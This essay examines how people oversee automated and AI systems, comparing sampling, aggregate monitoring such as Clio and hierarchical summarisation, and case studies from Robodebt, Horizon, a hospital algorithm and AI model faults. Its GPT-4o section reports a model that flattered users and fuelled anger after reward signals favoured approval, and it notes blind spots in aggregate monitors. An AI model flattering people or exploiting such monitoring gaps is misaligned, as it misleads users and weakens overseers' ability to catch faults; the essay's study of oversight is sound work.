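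The result also depends on the operator seeing only where the marbles land. If she looks at the funnel after one bad drop and finds a dent, she can repair it without dropping another 24. Similarly, an engineer who traces one absurd pay decision to a misplaced decimal point in the code has found a systematic defect from a single run. Paying an employee who was wrongly refused is not tampering, because it does not change how the system decides the next case.

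### What a clean sample can prove

The In Principle article allows people to check a selection of reversible results instead of all of them. How much they learn depends on the size of the selection. If a system fails in a proportion p of its outputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

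(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a reviewer reads 300 decisions and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a system that makes a million decisions a year, that still allows nearly 10,000 bad ones. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of containing a bad decision. These figures assume that she chooses the cases at random and recognises a bad decision when she reads it. The second assumption fails in the earlier example, because she would not recognise that the 20 women were wrongly refused.

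Makers of sterile medicines have the same difficulty. If 1% of the units in a batch are contaminated, the chance that 20 randomly chosen units are all clean is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the test would pass most such batches. Prince's *USP Sterility Test* also gives the 82% figure. To have a 95% chance of including a contaminated unit, the maker would have to test 299. Testing uses up the product, so proving absolute sterility would mean destroying every finished article, according to the USP, the US compendium of drug standards.

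### Releasing medicines on process data

For some medicines, regulators allow manufacturers to skip the sterility test and rely on knowledge of the process. The European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018) calls this parametric release. The manufacturer seals the product in its final container, sterilises it with heat or radiation, and releases the batch after reviewing critical measurements such as temperature, pressure and time. The Commission says these measurements may be more accurate and relevant than the test, which uses few samples and a culture medium in which some microorganisms may not grow. USP's *Terminally Sterilized Pharmaceutical Products* calls the test "statistically ill-suited" to these products because contaminated units are so rare.

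The process data can support much stronger conclusions than a test because heat kills microorganisms in a predictable way. Each organism has a D-value, the time that a given temperature takes to kill 90% of its population. If a vial starts with N₀ organisms, the expected number after t minutes is

N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

If each vial holds 100 organisms and the D-value is one minute, eight minutes of heating is expected to leave one contaminated vial in a million. To show this by sampling, a manufacturer would have to test three million vials without a failure, according to the 3/n rule.

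The formula is useful only if the heat reaches every vial and the organisms are no more heat-resistant than the manufacturer assumed. Validation has to establish both. The EMA's *Guideline on Parametric release* (2022), which covers veterinary medicines, calls for at least three runs in which the manufacturer measures how heat spreads through the steriliser and penetrates the load. It also calls for a biological test at the minimum level of the cycle, using organisms of known resistance, and for data from past batches. European Commission rules add checks on the number of organisms before each sterilisation, calibrated instruments, and a review of any change that might affect sterility. Two independent systems, such as two people or a person and a validated computer, must check each sterilisation record. If the process data are out of specification, the batch cannot be released on the basis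 of a passed sterility test.

Parametric release is therefore good evidence that people can sometimes guarantee outputs without examining them. It is weaker evidence for ignoring individual runs, because the manufacturer still records and reviews each sterilisation. The manufacturer also holds the batch until the review is complete, so what it learns prevents harm from that batch instead of only improving the next one.

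The method has a narrow scope even within medicine. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations* rejects it for aseptic processing, in which the manufacturer sterilises the drug and then fills the containers in a very clean room. A brief event during filling can let in microorganisms, and the available measurements give only indirect evidence of whether this has happened. The FDA therefore considers the sterility test essential there, despite its limitations.

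Most AI systems are more like the clean room than the steriliser. With the steriliser, we can calculate the probability that an item is sterile from the temperature and time. An employer can record the pay system's version, settings and inputs for every run, but there is no known formula to calculate the probability that a particular decision is fair from those records.

### Why testing cannot replace understanding when failures must be very rare

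Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants have to justify much greater confidence than any sample can give. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how these engineers do it and why their method is hard to apply to AI. Catastrophic failures must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of a commercial aircraft type. This requires a rate of no more than about one in a billion flight hours.

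If a system has run for n hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. For example, if we start by treating every hourly failure probability as equally likely, the chance of n more good hours after n good ones is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is close to one half when n is large. To be even 50% confident that a system will run for the next billion hours without failing, we would first have to test it for a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take more than a century.

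Aircraft makers avoid this by examining how a system is designed and built. If they have good reason to be 95% confident that it contains no faults, n hours without failure can support confidence in about 10n more. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10,000 hours of testing might then justify the first 100,000 hours of service, and that experience in service would justify each later period. The first users bear more risk than later ones, but the makers must show that even the initial risk is tolerable.

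Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. They recommend investigating every non-trivial failure, because a minor one may be a precursor to a catastrophe. This requires examining individual events as well as the failure rate.

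Bloomfield and Rushby consider it "currently infeasible" to understand an AI model well enough beforehand to justify 95% confidence that it contains no faults. Developers arrive at the model's behaviour by experiment on a limited set of training examples, and its internal workings are too opaque to support that confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that any prediction from past performance assumes that the future will be like the past, and software updates or changes in the surroundings can make that assumption false.

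Their main remedy is to put simpler systems around the AI as guards. A guard on the pay system could block every rise above 10%, and engineers could verify its few lines of code completely. The guard does check every output, but automatically. This works for limits that someone can define exactly. A guard cannot easily block "unfair" rises, because the firm has not yet worked out how to recognise them.

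The argument is weaker where some failures are tolerable. By the 3/n rule, a firm that can accept one bad pay decision in 1,000 needs to check about 3,000 decisions and find no errors, which is laborious but possible. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that direct testing may be feasible at about this level, provided that the sample represents the conditions of use and the testers can tell right outputs from wrong ones.

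### Trusting a system because it is reliable

Computational reliabilism is the view that people can be justified in trusting a system's outputs without understanding its mechanism. It extends the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. *Grounds for trust* (2019) gives the example of a good espresso. If it came from a reliable machine that you can use again, your next cup is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine had made the first one by luck, whether or not you know how either machine works.

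A good track record alone does not establish reliability. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, holds that reliability is a tendency to give correct outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up. Evidence for it includes the system's technical performance, whether it draws on sound scientific knowledge, and whether its results survive scrutiny by the relevant communities. As a warning, Durán cites a neural network that two researchers trained in 2016 to sort photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", reportedly with about 95% accuracy. Durán argues that this did not justify believing that a person was a criminal, because criminality is a social and legal concept that facial features cannot establish.

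A system's reliability also depends on the conditions in which it operates. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes the reasons that reliability provides as "defeasible", meaning that new evidence can overturn them, and ties them to the system's context. Suppose a credit model makes errors on 2% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones. If 5% of applicants are self-employed, its overall error rate is 2.9%. If a recession raises their share to 50%, the rate rises to 11%, even though the model is unchanged. An overseer can see this danger before any borrower defaults by monitoring the mix of applicants, but not by relying on last year's accuracy. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) treats robustness to such shifts, in addition to accuracy, as part of what it takes to know something from a model's output.

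Computational reliabilism also has trouble with single cases. If a doctor and a more reliable system disagree about a patient, the theory seems to imply that the doctor should defer. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) concludes that the theory cannot currently settle such disagreements. Durán also acknowledges a problem that the philosopher Paul Humphreys raised, that very serious errors can be too rare to affect a system's measured reliability.

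Computational reliabilism gives an overseer a reason to use outputs she has not checked, but Wojdyło's argument needs more than that. An overseer who knows that a system is right 97% of the time still doesn't know what is wrong in the other 3% or how to fix it.

### Summarising millions of conversations

Conversations with a chatbot have no natural equivalent of a refusal rate that an overseer could chart. AI developers now use language models to organize conversations so that people can survey them. *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) describes such a system at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A model extracts features such as the topic from each conversation. The system groups similar conversations, has a model write a title and description for each group, and arranges the groups into broader categories. Analysts can browse the categories without reading the conversations. In a test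 on synthetic conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

Anthropic found some problems that were visible only at this level. A network of automated accounts was using similar prompts to produce spam that would raise websites in search results. Their coordination broke Anthropic's rules even though no single conversation did, and Anthropic removed the accounts. This was misuse by customers, not a defect in the model. Clio also revealed defects in Anthropic's own safety filters, which had flagged job seekers' CVs because they contained personal information and had missed some harmful requests for translation. A whole group of wrongly flagged CVs points to a rule that someone can correct, rather than the accident that might explain a single case.

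Anthropic uses a related method, hierarchical summarisation, to monitor models that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can start with an overview and go down to particular cases. *Monitoring Computer Use via Hierarchical Summarization* (Sumers et al., 2025) gives click farms as an example of a harm that appears only in aggregate. One click on an advertisement is harmless, but thousands of automated clicks on it may be fraud.

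In both methods, software processes every conversation in the data it receives, but the human overseer reads summaries and so depends on a model to include what matters. To protect privacy, Clio also drops groups with too few users or conversations. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to three people with the same rare illness, their conversations might never form a group large enough for an analyst to see.

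## What have real failures shown about how defects are found and fixed?

Across five well-documented failures, people who knew how a system generally worked could correct a faulty rule or objective. When the design was sound but the software failed to carry it out, they usually needed evidence from particular runs to find the cause. Noticing that something was wrong was a separate problem, often solved by people reading single outputs. Two of the systems, an Australian debt scheme and a British accounting system, were ordinary software without machine learning. The others were a hospital algorithm and the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude.

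### An averaging rule that created false debts

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments from people who seemed to have under-reported their earnings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview of the commission's findings. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned each fortnight. The tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year, so the scheme divided the total evenly among the fortnights. It treated the result as the person's income unless they could show otherwise, sometimes for periods five years earlier.

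Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, or A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights, and correctly claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. The scheme divides 26,000 by 26 and assigns her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. Her benefit for those fortnights should then have been

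500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$100

Although she owes nothing, the scheme calculates that she was overpaid A$400 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her A$5,200, to which it could add a 10% penalty.

Income averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year, but many people on benefits have earnings that vary. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

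In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. They could tell this from a description of the proposal, without examining any debts.

The scheme went ahead partly because officials concealed the problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and that another intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. In 2017 the Ombudsman examined the scheme's business rules and concluded that they accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited this conclusion against their critics. Relying on general knowledge of a system is weak in this respect, because an overseer who works from a description depends on the honesty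 of whoever supplies it.

The government's own figures gave reason for suspicion. In early 2017 a department lawyer defended averaging as a last resort for people who provided no income information, but by 27 January that year, 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with, had debts based on averaging.

Meanwhile, some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and its members cancelled their debts because averaging alone could not prove a debt. That reason applied to every averaged debt, but the department running the scheme corrected the individual cases as directed and otherwise ignored the rulings. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reported that the department did not appeal against tribunal member Terry Carney's 2017 decisions, and that an appeal would have made them public. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)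 reported that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a significant tribunal ruling from 2017.

The tribunal had therefore found the systematic defect by examining individual outputs, but nobody used the finding to change the system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that neither department had a system for reviewing and learning from tribunal decisions. It also quotes a 2021 court judgment that the departments could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's rulings or appealing against them.

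Two people eventually took their cases to the Federal Court. In September 2019, while the second case was pending, the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government settled that case, and the court declared the same thing. The government also stopped raising debts on averaged income alone. In 2020 it announced that it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and write off debts of A$1.751 billion.

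Knowing how a system generally works is usually not enough to correct its past outputs, but here it largely was. The government cancelled all debts that rested wholly or partly on averaging, without first working out what each person had owed. It could do this because it could identify the averaged debts and was willing to give up money that some people did owe. Cancelling the debts could not undo the distress the demands had caused.

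Some of Robodebt's other faults did not follow from the averaging rule. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name. Reading the rule alone would not have revealed either fault. The Royal Commission recommended making the business rules of automated systems available to independent experts and considering a body to audit such systems. It also recommended a procedure for bringing important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention.

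### Reliable accounts in general, false shortfalls in particular

At the UK Post Office, confidence in the software as a whole made it harder for people to show that their own accounts were wrong. From about 2000, branches kept their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches responsible, and it prosecuted many of them. A group of 555 subpostmasters sued, arguing that bugs or other problems with Horizon had produced false shortfalls.

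During the trial, the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies (2019) noted that the Post Office called the software "robust" and that English law presumed software to be reliable. Yet software licences commonly warn customers that programs contain errors.

Even if Horizon had been highly reliable, this would not have shown that a particular shortfall was real. Let b be the proportion of monthly branch accounts in which a bug creates a false shortfall, and t the proportion in which theft creates a real one. Ignoring other causes, the probability that a given shortfall is false is

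b / (b + t)

Suppose b is one in 10,000, so that the software is right 99.99% of the time. If theft is just as rare, half of all shortfalls are false. With 10,000 branches, that would be 12 false shortfalls and 12 real ones a year. The 99.99% figure covers all accounts, but the people under suspicion were those whose accounts showed a shortfall.

In the Post Office Horizon case, the High Court had to decide, among other things, whether bugs could have caused discrepancies in branch accounts (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*). This required evidence about specific faults. The two sides' experts discussed a table of 29 bugs, and the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists each bug with the years in which it affected branches.

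A list of bugs does not show what happened at a particular branch either. The Post Office's opening submissions, which the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has published, included a section on "the need to address likelihood and extent". This is a fair point, since a real bug may have had no effect on a given account. To find out, someone would need knowledge of the run, in Creel's terms, which means examining that branch's transactions from the time of the shortfall.

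The court found that Horizon was "not remotely robust" from 2000 to 2010, slightly more robust in the following years, and more robust from 2017, according to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020). But the 2017 improvement did not help a subpostmaster whom the Post Office had accused on the basis of accounts from 2005.

### A hospital algorithm with the wrong target

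In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the health systems treated the prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. But Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, largely because they had less access to care.

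The algorithm could predict costs accurately and still choose the wrong people. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses. Next year one will receive $10,000 of care, and the other, who finds it harder to see a doctor, will receive $7,000. If the algorithm predicts both costs perfectly and the programme admits everyone above $8,000, the programme will turn the second patient away. A doctor reading that patient's score would see a moderate number, with nothing to show that it was too low.

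To find the bias, the researchers had to compare the algorithm's scores with separate information about patients' health. Checking its accuracy would not have revealed the bias, because the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that a conventional evaluation would have accepted cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity and cleared the model. A control chart has the same limit, since it can't show that a process has always been wrong without an outside standard.

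This is the clearest case for Wojdyło's kind of overseer. The researchers found the gap in aggregate data and explained it from their knowledge of what the algorithm predicted, without having to work out why any particular patient got their score. Without the bias, the Black share of the patients selected for extra help would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. The researchers later developed a corrected version that was much fairer and more accurate.

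The correction depended on having a better target to predict. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating* describes a later method for choosing between targets, which compares total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. The paper reports that the method could identify the least biased of the three from small samples, using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre and cautioned that their findings might not apply elsewhere.

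### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before the release.

The aggregate results were mostly good. The model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, including those about behaviour. In A/B tests, which compare how users respond to two versions, the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who talk to each new OpenAI model at length reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None specifically identified sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company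 trusted the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this fault. They relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also introduced as a reward signal, a score used in training to make some responses more likely than others. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings can make the model more flattering and also improve its test results. The staff who talked to the model judged it by a different standard, though a vague one.

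OpenAI initially thought that several changes that each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. This defect was in the objective, so general knowledge of the training could explain it, but the first sign of it before release came from people reading individual conversations.

OpenAI could stop the behaviour without fully explaining it. By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But the faulty model had already been available to everyone for several days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

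OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over concerns about behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

A year later, OpenAI documented another fault in more detail. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that responses in the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so the average Nerdy response had nearly 80 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

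This concentration led the investigators to the reward signal for the Nerdy personality. They compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets the signal tended to favour the outputs with the words. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data. The next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training by then and had the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against it in Codex, its coding tool.

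Counting uses of the word "goblin" was much more informative here than reading individual responses, because a single goblin could be an ordinary joke. But somebody had to know which word to count. OpenAI first included "goblin" and "gremlin" in a check because a safety researcher had seen a few of each and asked for the words to be added.

### Server faults that averages hid

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the software and servers that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic had not meant to change the models' behaviour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes the bugs in detail. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so that an answer to an English question might contain Thai characters. The third caused a shortcut for finding the most probable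 next word to sometimes return completely wrong results.

At first, the routing bug affected only 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. If a misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, the overall success rate would have fallen by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points. On a test of 1,000 questions with a normal success rate of 80%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points, so the test could not have detected the fall. After a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, the share of misrouted requests reached 16% in the worst hour. By the same calculation, the success rate would have fallen by 3.2 points, which the test would have had a reasonable chance of detecting.

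Some users fared much worse than this average because once the system had sent one of their messages to the wrong server, it was likely to send their next ones there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so an error along the way may not spoil the final answer. The results were also noisy, and Anthropic was not running its quality tests continuously on the live systems, where a routing fault occurs. The company had noticed more complaints but at first could not distinguish the increase from ordinary variation in feedback. The bugs also caused different symptoms on different hardware, so together they looked like random deterioration.

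Anthropic's privacy rules made diagnosis harder because they limit when engineers can look at conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers could know that complaints were rising but be unable to examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce the fault. Removing the rules would have taken protection away from millions of people whose conversations have nothing to do with any bug. Anthropic instead promised tools for investigating users' reports while keeping that protection. It said that users' specific examples had helped isolate the bugs.

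The bug in the shortcut also shows how engineers' general understanding can be wrong. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related fault. Its engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers eventually wrote a short piece of code that reproduced the error and shared it with the team responsible for the software. Anthropic also replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation. As a precaution, it undid the August change on Sonnet 4 as well, although it had not managed to reproduce the bug there.

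In April 2026 the company published a comparable account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which covers three more causes of worse answers. It is particularly useful because the causes were of different kinds:

| Change in Claude Code | How Anthropic found the problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| On 4 March, it reduced the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times | Users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent | It restored the higher setting on 7 April |
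| On 26 March, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in sessions that had been idle for an hour | Engineers investigated users' reports and took over a week to confirm the cause | It fixed the code on 10 April |
| On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short | Engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time, and a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop | It removed the instruction on 20 April |

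Anthropic could correct the setting and the instruction without tracing any session. It had expected slightly lower intelligence from the first change, based on its tests, but had misjudged how much users would mind. The deletion bug was harder to find. The design was to delete old reasoning once, so nobody who knew only the design would have expected the model to keep losing the reasoning behind its actions. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and it appeared only in sessions that had been idle.

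Even so, a reader of the code could have found this bug without a record of any session. Anthropic later gave its model Opus 4.7 the faulty code changes and the related code, and it found the bug, though the earlier Opus 4.6 did not. This was easier than the original task because the engineers already knew which changes to submit. But the result suggests that understanding a program's structure better can sometimes replace knowing what happened when it ran.

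Users can also spot problems from trends if they have kept records. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading or editing a file. InfoQ (2026) reports that she found a shift from researching a problem first towards editing code first. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but does not confirm everything in her analysis. It is hard to establish such a shift from one session, because a model may have good reason to start editing immediately.

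### Faulty rules and faulty execution

In Robodebt, the hospital algorithm and the ChatGPT update, the system did what its designers had programmed or trained it to do. People could therefore explain the defect from the rule, the target or the reward signal, and changing that would correct later outputs. With Horizon and the server bugs, a correct description of the intended design would not have revealed the fault. The evidence was in what the software had done on particular occasions.

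The type of fault did not determine as clearly how it could be detected. The ChatGPT fault was in the objective, but aggregate tests looked good and people sensed the problem in conversation. The routing bug was an execution fault, but a sensitive enough test on the live servers could have detected it without anyone reading an answer. These cases support Wojdyło's claim more strongly for choosing a repair than for noticing that one is needed.

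Gathering evidence from particular runs also takes much less work than checking every output. Anthropic's engineers needed only a few examples that they could reproduce, and each fix then applied to all later requests. An overseer can leave most outputs unread if she keeps records, lets people report bad results, and has someone investigate the reports. Robodebt had the tribunal to examine individual debts, but no one to investigate the bad results people reported.

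Five cases cannot establish how often the pattern holds. Even if they were a random sample and all fitted the pattern, the formula for a clean sample would still allow up to 45% of failures to be exceptions. The sample is also far from random, because failures become famous when they last a long time or harm many people. A defect that someone notices on a dashboard on its first day rarely leads to a public inquiry, and a defect that nobody finds never does. The evidence also varies in quality, since courts and commissions with legal powers investigated Robodebt and Horizon, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated their own failures. The cases do show that general knowledge is sometimes enough to correct a system and sometimes not.

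An overseer also cannot tell at the start what kind of fault she is dealing with. When users began complaining about Claude, the cause could have been the model, its instructions or the servers, and Anthropic had to investigate to find out which. If an employer keeps only the averages from its pay system because it expects any defect to be in the rule, it may not have the records it needs to find a defect somewhere else.

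## Do people oversee better by reviewing single outputs or by watching the whole?

In experiments, people who review an AI system's recommendations one at a time often let its bias through, even when they know about it. This does not prove that watching the whole works better, because none of the experiments on AI described below compared overseers who saw separate outputs with overseers who saw overall figures for the same defect. They are better evidence of why case-by-case review fails and of what people can do with knowledge of how a system generally works.

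### Telling a bad output from a good one

A reviewer decides whether an AI output contains an error, much as a radar operator decides whether a faint mark is a plane or noise. Psychologists analyse such tasks with signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to human oversight. The theory separates two influences on a reviewer's results. Sensitivity is how well she can tell errors from correct outputs. Response bias is how readily she reports an error, given the evidence she sees.

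Suppose a pay system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer reports 80% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones. She catches 16 errors and misses four, but she also raises 98 false alarms, so only 14% of her reports concern a real error. Her colleagues may get tired of investigating good decisions, and she may respond by reporting only the clearest cases. If her false-alarm rate drops to 1% but her ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones stays the same, she will raise about ten false alarms, but she will catch only eight errors and miss 12.

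The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. It is about 2.1 for both versions of this reviewer. To catch more errors without raising more false alarms, she needs better evidence or better training, because being stricter or more lenient only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other.

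How readily the overseer should report a decision depends on how bad it is to miss a wrong decision compared with reporting a right one. There are 49 right decisions for every wrong one, so if the two errors are equally bad, she should report a decision only when the evidence is at least 49 times as likely if the decision is wrong as if it is right. If a miss is 49 times as bad, she should report the decision whenever the evidence is more likely if it is wrong.

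Automation bias can reduce both a reviewer's sensitivity to errors and her willingness to report them. A reviewer who accepts the system's score without opening the employee's file is less sensitive because she has less evidence. One who sees a problem in the file but still defers to the system has become less willing to report errors. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that automation bias is especially likely when a system is highly reliable. This makes rare errors even harder to catch, since the reviewer seldom sees one and has good reason to expect the next output to be fine.

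### Why unfairness is harder to see

A reviewer can sometimes check an inaccurate output against a fact. If the pay system credits an employee with two years' service and her contract shows eight, the system is wrong. Langer and colleagues point out that reviewers can't check for unfairness this way until somebody chooses a standard. One standard might require the system to give pay rises to equal shares of men and women, and another might require equal shares only among those who deserve a rise. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women deserve a rise, a system that rewards exactly those 100 people meets the second standard but violates the first.

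Overseers may not get to choose the standard they apply. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) observes that the Act requires providers to document a system's expected accuracy, both overall and for particular groups. Overseers at the firm using the system therefore seem to be responsible for comparing its performance with those figures. It is unclear whether they must also accept the provider's interpretation of fairness. Without an agreed standard, it is also hard to show afterwards that an overseer was too deferential, and the paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

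Even with a standard, one output may contain almost no evidence of unfairness. But neither method is better in general, as a comparison using signal detection theory shows. Suppose a defect lowers every woman's pay rise by a tenth of a standard deviation. Someone looking at one rise has a sensitivity of only 0.1, little better than guessing. Averaging n independent rises multiplies this by √n, so an overseer who knows what the average should be and looks at 400 rises has a sensitivity of 2. If the defect instead lowers one woman's rise by three standard deviations, someone reading her file has a sensitivity of 3, while the overseer looking at the average of 400 rises has a sensitivity of 3/√400, or 0.15.

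### People reviewing biased recommendations

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a large experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums for five minutes and decide how much of a profitable investment to return to a lender. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

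Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. They earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from a fair AI, and a third from a generic one.

The professionals followed both kinds of AI equally, but not very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

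Even this weak influence changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. If its advice changed one choice in 20, a person making 12 choices would probably notice nothing, but it would have changed nearly 300 of the 5,724 choices made by the 477 people who used it. A professional could feel independent of the AI, and mostly be right, while the group's decisions shifted in the direction of its advice.

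The experiment is also a modest test of correcting a system instead of reviewing its outputs. Taking gender and nationality out of the model helped women more than having a professional consider each recommendation. But the lending model's accuracy fell from 92% to 85%, measured without a separate test set, and the professionals' choices still showed bias over nationality. Some professionals also overrode fair recommendations to favour the kind of applicant they preferred.

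In follow-up interviews, participants asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's summary, recommends shifting from individual oversight to an integrated system in which organisations continuously monitor outcomes and show decision-makers data on their own possible biases. This recommendation is a reasonable inference from the results, but the experiment did not test such a system.

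People followed AI advice much more closely in a US experiment published in 2025. *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 online participants. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had equally good CVs. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded the scenario if anyone chose him. Everyone completed the first scenario without AI, then saw simulated recommendations with no bias, moderate bias and severe bias.

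Participants showed no significant racial preference without AI or with neutral AI recommendations. For high-status jobs, they chose more white than non-white candidates 49% of the time without AI, 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates, and 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the recommendations were moderately biased, the bias in participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's.

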